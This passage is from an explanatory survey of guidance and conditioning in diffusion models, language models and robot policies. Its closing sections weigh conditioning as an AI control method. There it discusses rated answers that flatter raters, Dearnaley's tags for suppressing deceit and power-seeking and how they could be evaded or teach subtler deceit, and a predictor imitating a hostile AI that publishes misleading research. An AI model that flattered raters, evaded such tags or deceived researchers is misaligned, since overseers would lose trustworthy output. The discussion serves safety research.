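3. If it is above the threshold, the sampler adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text, runs the model again and uses the result as the reference prediction, with γ = 1.5.

The added words are temporary, and the second run can reuse nearly all the stored work from the first. The table gives average scores on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and code:

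| Model | No guidance | Every token guided | Only uncertain tokens guided | Share of tokens guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 22% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 13% |

Guiding every token did almost nothing for three of the models and hurt the strongest one. On competition mathematics problems, guiding only the tokens where Qwen3-8B was uncertain raised its score from 73.8% to 78.3%, while guiding only those where it was fairly sure lowered it to 71.7%. In image generators, guidance likewise worked best at middle noise levels and did harm elsewhere.

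The last gains in the table are somewhat inflated because each model's threshold was chosen as the best of five after seeing the results. DeepSeek-R1-7B also tended to repeat itself in these tests because the sampler always took the most likely token. Its score on one science test rose from 29% to 52%, and part of that gain must come from reducing the repetition.

### Language models that fill in blanks

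Some language models are diffusion models. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling* (2025) trains such a model with the condition sometimes blanked out, then guides it with the formula above.

*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) works out the distribution of texts that a guided masked diffusion model produces if all its predictions are exact. For texts of one token, this is the tilted distribution, so guidance moves probability away from tokens that the wanted class shares with other classes. If the class shares no tokens with the others, guidance has no effect at any scale.

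With two tokens, guidance doesn't produce the tilted distribution, just as it doesn't with images. For example, a model might generate two-word film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The positive reviews are split evenly between "simply wonderful" and "not bad", and the negative ones between "not good" and "too bad". Neither positive review is ever negative, so the tilted distribution keeps them at 50% each for every γ. But "not" and "bad" both appear in negative reviews, and by the paper's formula, guidance reduces "not bad" to 20% at γ = 3 and to about 1% at γ = 7.5.

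An ordinary left-to-right model gives the same percentages here. When it chooses the first word, guidance lowers the probability of "not" because negative reviews also start with it, and the model can't yet account for the "bad" that will follow. The whole text therefore comes out wrong even though the formula is right for each token.

Image guidance similarly pushes samples toward the edge of a class. In both cases, guidance shifts samples toward examples whose parts look least like the alternatives, even when other examples belong to the class just as certainly. The image result holds even when each sample is a single number, whereas guided text can go wrong only when it has at least two tokens.

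The exact formulas cover only one and two tokens and one of two common ways of adding guidance to such models. In small experiments by He and colleagues, a trained network matched the theory at low guidance scales but departed from it at high ones, probably because strong guidance makes the blanks fill in so suddenly that a sampler with a fixed number of steps can't keep up.

### Better actions from mixed data

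Robots and game-playing agents can use guidance to outperform the examples they learned from. An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action a in a situation s. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour, including its mistakes. Improving on the recordings requires information about which actions were good.

The usual measure is *advantage*. V(s) is the average future reward when the agent starts in situation s and follows its usual policy. Q(s, a) is the average when it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference:

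A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a robot grasps a cup slowly half the time and quickly half the time, succeeding in 80% of slow attempts and 40% of quick ones. Its average is 60%, so a slow grasp has an advantage of +0.2 and a quick one −0.2. (Because Q is an average, one lucky quick grasp doesn't make quick grasping a good action.)

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that guidance toward high-advantage actions improves a policy. The argument has five steps:

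1. In every situation, the average advantage of the old policy's own actions is zero, by definition.
2. Multiply each action's probability by f(A), where f is never negative and never decreases as A grows, and rescale. This shifts probability toward better actions, so the average advantage is now zero or more.
3. A classic result in reinforcement learning says that a policy with this property does at least as well as the old one.
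4. Attach a label "good" to actions with a probability proportional to f(A). By Bayes' rule, the policy in step 2 is then the old policy conditioned on "good".
5. Guidance at scale γ replaces f(A) with f(A)^γ, which also never decreases, so the guided policy is an improvement too.

With f(A) = exp(A/0.2), raising γ from 1 to 2 increases how often the robot grasps slowly from 88% to 98%, and its success rate from 75% to 79%. This choice of f gives the same target as reinforcement learning with a penalty for deviating from the old policy.

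The proof assumes exact advantages and a sampler that produces the tilted distribution, which guided samplers don't do. In the experiments, Frans and colleagues labelled an action "good" if its advantage was at least zero, so f is 1 or 0, and raising it to a power doesn't change it. In theory, increasing γ above 1 should therefore make no difference, but higher scales often helped. The sampling errors described in earlier sections may be the reason.

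The tests took place in simulation, where agents learned from fixed recordings without any new practice. The method was best or tied for best on 13 of 17 tasks, although many of the differences are uncertain because each task had only four runs. On "square", a task recorded from skilled human operators, the method succeeded 50% of the time, against 16% for the better of two other diffusion-based methods.

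In a simpler version that doesn't estimate advantage, the policy learns to act with and without a stated goal, such as a position in a maze, and guidance exaggerates the goal's effect. Compared with conditioning on the goal alone, guidance at γ = 3 raised the success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three. In the largest point maze, success rose from 4% to 30%. Frans and colleagues present the method as a replacement for only one component of reinforcement learning, because something else still has to estimate which actions are good.

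### Policies that ignore the label

Step 4 assumes that a policy trained with a label will respond to it. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) found that policies often don't respond when the label is the advantage itself, given as a number. They trained such policies on 20 simulated tasks and made three measurements.

In the first, they requested a particular advantage, let the policy produce an action, and rated that action with the value estimator. The ratings hardly depended on the request, especially in long tasks, and when they requested a high advantage, the action was usually rated below it.

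In the second test, Zhou and Levine computed how the training loss would change the weights when each action was labeled with its true advantage, then did the same with random advantages. The two directions were almost identical (a cosine similarity close to 1), so the network was learning nearly the same thing whether the labels were right or wrong.

For the third, moving the request from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the action less than half as much as drawing different starting noise did. Using a transformer, a larger class of network, did not solve the problem.

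The likely cause is the data. A recording usually contains only one action for any exact situation, so a network can predict the action well from the situation alone and gets little evidence about what a better or worse action would look like. Zhou and Levine made two changes to training:

- **A separate correction.** One network learns to act without the label. A second learns only what to add to the first network's prediction when the label is present, so it can't reduce the loss by relearning ordinary imitation.
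- **Imagined actions.** For each recorded situation, the unlabelled policy proposes several other actions, and the value estimator rates them. The second network then sees good and bad actions for the same situation. More than about seven proposals brought no further benefit.

Both changes made the policies respond more to the label and succeed more often, and using them together worked best.

Even an obedient policy has a problem with numerical labels. If the label y equals the true advantage plus noise with variance σ², guidance aims at

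π(a | s) · exp(−γ(y − A)² / 2σ²)

This favours actions whose advantage is close to the requested value, y. With y = 1, σ = 1 and γ = 3, an action with an advantage of 2 gets only 22% of the weight of one with an advantage of 1, the same as an action with an advantage of 0. Requesting a very large advantage doesn't solve this, because the policy wasn't trained on such labels.

Zhou and Levine instead use the difference between a high request y₊ and a low one y₋. The guidance direction for a single request y is (y − A)/σ² times the gradient of the advantage A, so it reverses once the advantage exceeds the request. Subtracting the direction for y₋ from the one for y₊ leaves (y₊ − y₋)/σ² times the gradient, which always points toward higher advantage. The refiner in Stable Diffusion XL similarly subtracts the prediction for a low aesthetic score. The derivation covers only finished actions, so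 the method presumably still has the sampling error of ordinary guidance.

Across 26 simulated tasks, the full method beat eight others, including the one by Frans and colleagues. The contrast between two requests helped a lot on the six tasks with near-expert recordings, where a high request easily falls outside the data. On the other 20 tasks, which had varied, often aimless recordings, a policy that reliably followed requests did about equally well with ordinary guidance or a plain request for a high advantage. A simpler method, sampling several actions and taking the one with the highest estimated value, slightly beat the new method on these 20 tasks when given enough samples, but it needed much more computation per action.

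### On real robots

The largest real-world test used conditioning but mostly avoided guidance. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a robot's arms from camera images and a written instruction. A value estimator compared the progress after each action with its earlier prediction, and the result was added to the training data as the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The robots practised, sometimes with corrections from people, and the model learned from both good and bad attempts. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and on some of the hardest tasks the robots completed more than twice as much work per hour and failed about half as often.

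These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new practice data and the human corrections. But when the researchers compared ways of learning from such data, conditioning did significantly better than a more traditional reinforcement learning method. Their results don't contradict Zhou and Levine's, since a binary label is easier to learn than a number, and repeated practice shows the model good and bad actions in similar situations.

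The researchers didn't rely on high guidance scales because, according to a footnote in the paper, these can push actions to the extremes of the training data and make the robot move aggressively. This is the edge effect again, and on a robot it can break things. Instead, they changed how good an action had to be to count as "positive", which they had to set before training.

Guidance has also worked on a physical robot when the reference prediction had the fault that guidance was meant to remove. *ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used guidance to remove the jerks and pauses that robots copy from human demonstrations. The model plans a short series of movements at once, and its attention layers keep them consistent with one another. For the reference prediction, Park and colleagues altered three of those layers so that they processed each movement separately. Guiding the model away from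 this jerky version, with the same instruction in both predictions, raised the score for picking up and placing strawberries from 44% to 74%. When the reference prediction was instead made by removing the instruction, the score was 50%.

Each strawberry score comes from only three sets of ten trials, but the methods ranked in the same order in a second physical task and in two sets of simulations. That ranking also agrees with the autoguidance experiments on images, where a weaker model's prediction with the same label was a better reference than a prediction without the label.

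## When does asking for a good outcome fail to bring one?

Some AI safety researchers hope to control advanced models by conditioning. The model would learn from texts labelled with people's ratings, and a developer would then ask it for text with a high rating. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people rate highly. In theory the two methods can have the same target if RLHF also penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but developers often make that penalty too weak for the targets to match.

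### Asking for a 9 instead of a 10

The first argument for conditioning is that it preserves variety. RLHF pushes a model toward the few texts with the highest ratings, while a conditional model learns the whole range of texts that earned each rating. Someone who wants twenty different openings for a story should probably use the conditional model.

Conditioning also lets a user ask for a rating that good writers often get. In Bayes' rule, p(c | x) can't be more than 1, so

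p(x | c) ≤ p(x) / p(c)

If 5% of human answers get a 9, asking the model for a 9 can make any given answer at most 20 times as likely as it was before. Raising the guidance scale γ above 1 loosens this limit, and RLHF with a weak penalty has no such limit.

The limit matters because a label records only that somebody rated an answer highly. Suppose that 505 of 10,000 answers get a 9 and five get a 10, and that five of the 9s and four of the 10s earned their rating by flattering the rater. Asking for a 9 then produces flattery about 1% of the time, compared with 80% for a 10. Conditioning still favours answers that exploit the rater's weaknesses, and more so as the request becomes more extreme, just as strong guidance toward a quality label favoured glossy pictures.

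The price is a harder learning task, and the model may write worse as a result.

The case is less clear for agents. The post *safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes the same idea for the video game Breakout. A model learns from recordings of people playing, and when asked for a high score, it tries to play like a person who gets one. But variety is less useful for agents, because a robot, for example, usually needs only one reliable way to load a dishwasher. It is also unclear how much safety comes from calling the model a predictor. A model that predicts what a dishonest person would do next, and then does it, acts dishonestly even if it has no goals of its own.

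### Tags for deceit and crime

A more detailed proposal comes from Dearnaley, in *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. It extends the good and bad markers that Korbak and colleagues tested:

1. The developer lists behaviours to control, such as deceit, power-seeking, crime and anger.
2. A classifier goes through the pretraining text and puts tags around each sentence that shows one of them.
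3. The model trains on all the text, tags included, so it learns to predict when a tag is coming.
4. During generation, the sampler sets the probability of every forbidden tag to zero.
5. The developer also records what that probability was beforehand, as a warning of what the model was about to do.

The main argument for this is that the classifier only has to catch text written in the past by people who had no reason to evade it. Under RLHF, in contrast, the model trains against a reward model and may learn to fool it. The tags are also flexible, since a developer can permit anger in a novel and forbid it in a customer service assistant.

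The tags miss whatever the classifier misses, though. Suppose 5% of sentences are deceitful and the classifier catches 90% of them. If a model has learned the data perfectly and can't open a deceit tag, about 0.5% of its sentences will still be deceitful. That is a tenfold improvement, but the remaining deceit is the kind that the classifier misses, so checking the output with the same classifier won't reveal it.

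One reader of the post also objected that a model trained this way contains a switch for bad behaviour, which a bug or leaked weights could turn on. Dearnaley agrees that releasing the weights of a model with a crime tag would be unwise, and suggests training a second model to copy the first with the tag permanently off. The copy would be bad at writing crime fiction. Another reader pointed out that a model unable to write anything "bad" could not warn of a danger. The answer is to tag acts of deceit but not reports of them, which requires a classifier that can tell the two apart.

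A third reader asked why the developer shouldn't simply classify the model's output and train against deceit. Dearnaley would run the classifier on the output too, but warns that training on its results could teach the model subtler deceit. He also concedes that the developer has to name the behaviours in advance, that skilled attackers can probably still get past the tags, and that a superintelligent system might invent kinds of misconduct that no tag covers.

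Maini and colleagues later tested a similar idea, using a model's own prediction of a harmfulness tag as a warning, and it helped. But they used a small model and one broad category of harm. For deceit and power-seeking in highly capable models, the proposal is still supported only by argument.

### Scores that the data don't contain

Even with accurate labels, a request can fail if it asks for an outcome outside the training data. Suppose the scores in the training data stop at 10 and a user asks for 12. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action a as p(a) · p(12 | a) / p(12), which is zero divided by zero. The network will still produce an action, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain it.

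Developers do request better outcomes than any in the training data. Decision Transformer is a well-known network that predicts an agent's next action from recent events and a requested *return*, the total reward still to come. In its original tests on two Atari games, the requested return was about five times the highest in the data. The evidence that such high requests do harm is mostly indirect. For example, Zhou and Levine got better results on near-expert recordings when they stopped relying on a single high request.

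A request can also fail when the data contain the requested score but few examples of the best way to reach it. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that involves no chance. The agent first chooses between two routes and then scores points until its first mistake. Each correct move earns 1 point on the first route and half a point on the second. The recorded agent chose the routes equally often, but moved correctly only 10% of the time on the first and 50% on the second.

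An agent can score 5 points with five correct moves on the first route, which happens about once in 100,000 attempts, or with ten on the second, which happens about once in 1,000. A model asked for 5 points will therefore almost always take the second route, although an agent that plays well scores twice as much on the first. To get the first route, the user has to request more points than the second can give, which in a game of 20 moves means more than 10. Fewer than one recording in ten billion has a score that high. A method that estimates the value of each move separately avoids the problem because it needs examples of the individual moves, not of a whole successful game.

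Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw this happen in simulation. They recorded random walks around a goal that gave points, surrounded by a ring that took points away. Most walks that reached the goal lost more points in the ring than they gained at the goal, and the policies conditioned on return never learned to get a positive score. When the reward rose gradually toward the goal, the policies did well. On standard maze tasks, which required combining parts of different recordings, they did much worse than methods that estimate values. They did better on a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, where the data were 25 good but imperfect human recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes Decision Transformer as close to copying recorded behaviour, with the same limits.

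### Copying the winners of a lottery

Asking for a good outcome can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action always earns a reward of 5, and a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A model trained on recordings of both and asked for 10 will always gamble, because the safe action never earned 10. It can't reproduce the luck behind the recorded wins, so its average reward is only 1. More data won't help, because the gamble is the only way to get 10.

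Here the user could ask for 5, but a modest request doesn't always work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice among three actions that occur equally often in the data. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but never gives exactly 1. Of the recorded attempts that earned 1, two thirds used the first action and one third used the second. A model asked for 1 copies this mixture, so its average reward is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or −0.17.

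Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how much chance the method can tolerate. Let H be the number of steps, each paying at most 1, let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and let α be the share of recordings that reach the requested total. If the user lowers the request as points come in, the average result falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

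If ε is 0.001, the game lasts ten steps and one recording in ten reaches the requested total, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points. If only one recording in a hundred reaches it, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which is more than the game's maximum score, so the guarantee is worthless. When ε is zero, the right request gives the best possible policy, provided that the data include that policy and the model has learned the data perfectly.

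Asking for a good outcome fails when the request doesn't match the goal. Gambling is the right choice for someone who needs exactly 10 and has no use for less. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that when a label marks the success the user wants, exact conditioning on it never lowers the success rate, even when chance is involved. But the gain can be tiny. If two actions occur equally often and succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

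The improvement depends on how much the choice of action matters. In Russo's theorem, the relative gain from a single choice equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and the recorded agent took the good action 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so conditioning on success makes the agent choose the good action half the time and raises its success rate from 18% to 50%.

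Russo also shows how to turn payoffs into a label that preserves the original goal, by marking each recording as a success with a probability proportional to its payoff. In the first example, the safe action gets the label half the time and the gamble a tenth of the time. If the two are equally common in the data, a model conditioned on success takes the safe action 83% of the time, and its average payoff is 4.3.

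Developers more often count every outcome above some threshold as a success. This can work better than the proportional label if the threshold isn't too high. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, one of which reliably scored about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 but often scored near 0 or 1. A fairly high threshold picked out the reliable option more sharply, but a very high one favoured the volatile options and did worse than choosing at random.

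### Taking the luck out of the label

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained in this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing the goal gives no information about how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. A payoff of 10 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble won. Their method, ESPER, replaces the label:

1. One network sorts the recordings into groups according to what the agent did. A second network tries to use the groups to predict the environment's next response, and the first learns to make the groups useless for this.
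2. A third network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the example, every gamble would get the label 1 and every safe action the label 5, so a request for 5 would produce the safe action. The table shows each method's best result on three tasks, where the highest possible average is 1. The last column shows results for Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions.

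| Task | Conditioned on return | ESPER | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 (sliding puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The failure is therefore real, at least in games built to include chance. The paper is inconsistent about Connect Four, where the text gives the first method's result as at most 0.2. As the theory predicts, the policy conditioned on return did no better on 2048 when trained on all five million recorded steps than on 5% of them. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER needs a good model of the environment and that its two competing networks can be hard to train.

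In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards and blends different behaviours that have the same average return. Their policy receives a learned code for the agent's future behaviour, and training penalises any information in the code about chance events. To act, the system draws many codes, estimates the average return of each and uses the one with the highest estimate. It did much better than Decision Transformer on highly random simulated tasks.

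Both remedies reintroduce an estimate of average value, which conditioning on the return was supposed to make unnecessary. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) continues in this direction, using estimated action values to align the policy's behaviour with the requested return.

This problem mostly disappears when a language model writes a single answer. Russo points out that each token is added to the text, so a model that repeats the same choices produces the same answer. Once the model searches the web, runs programs or talks to a person, the outcome again depends partly on events outside its control. This is a stronger reason than the lower value of variety to expect conditioning to work better on text than on agents.

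### When the likeliest author is a hostile AI

A good outcome can also have a cause the user never intended. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor that infers what kind of world would contain the text in its prompt. The user can specify what a document or camera shows, but not what is true. If someone asks for footage of a diamond sitting safely in its vault, the footage may come from a world where a thief has covered the camera with a screen showing the diamond.

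A small example comes from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI do what people intend), it wrote that there is no single solution. When the title named the research group ARC as the source, it wrote that the report presented a full solution, then summarised the contents in general terms. The second prompt specified only a document that claimed success, and the model produced one.

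The larger risk, according to the paper, comes from requests for work beyond what people are likely to produce. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was probably played by people, while one from 2022 almost certainly involved a computer. Similarly, a model asked for brilliant research may predict that the author is an AI. If it also predicts that some AIs are hostile and would publish misleading work, it may produce the text it predicts such an AI would write. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent, because a rough imitation could still mislead people.

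Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile AI that could fake any result, and 1 in 10,000 to people solving the problem within a year. If a document appears to solve the problem, the odds are ten to one that the hostile AI wrote it. If the document instead reports a modest result that people would produce one time in ten, the chance that the hostile AI wrote it is about 1%.

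The evidence covers only the early steps of this argument. One version of GPT-3.5 finished an essay on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", though its training as an assistant may have encouraged that. The same version often classified news articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, but not when the same articles had earlier dates. This suggests that the model may treat an unlikely prompt as fake, although its answers were erratic. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives no example of a model that imitated a hostile AI because a request was too ambitious. A real network might instead write poor research when asked for something far beyond its training data.

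The paper suggests several precautions, each with a weakness:

- **Record sources.** The developer can attach a web address and date to each training document, then request work from a trusted site. This rules out many parodies and forgeries, but an address can be faked too.
- **Ask about a world with less AI.** The prompt could describe a disaster that destroyed the chip factories. The risk still can't fall below the model's estimate that a hostile AI already exists and is faking the evidence.
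- **Train only on older text.** A model that has seen nothing recent has less reason to suspect an AI author, but it also knows less.
- **Remove AI-written text.** The model might then learn never to predict an AI's writing. Some such text would probably slip through, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write for it.
- **Divide the work.** Many short projects are each more believable than one great breakthrough. But if each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating a hostile AI, a thousand runs will produce about one such case.

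The remaining option is to ask for less. The inequality that limited flattery applies here too, so a request to which the model assigns a 10% probability can make a hostile source at most ten times as probable as before. The paper accepts the resulting limit, that conditioning can't safely produce work beyond the reach of any plausible human society.
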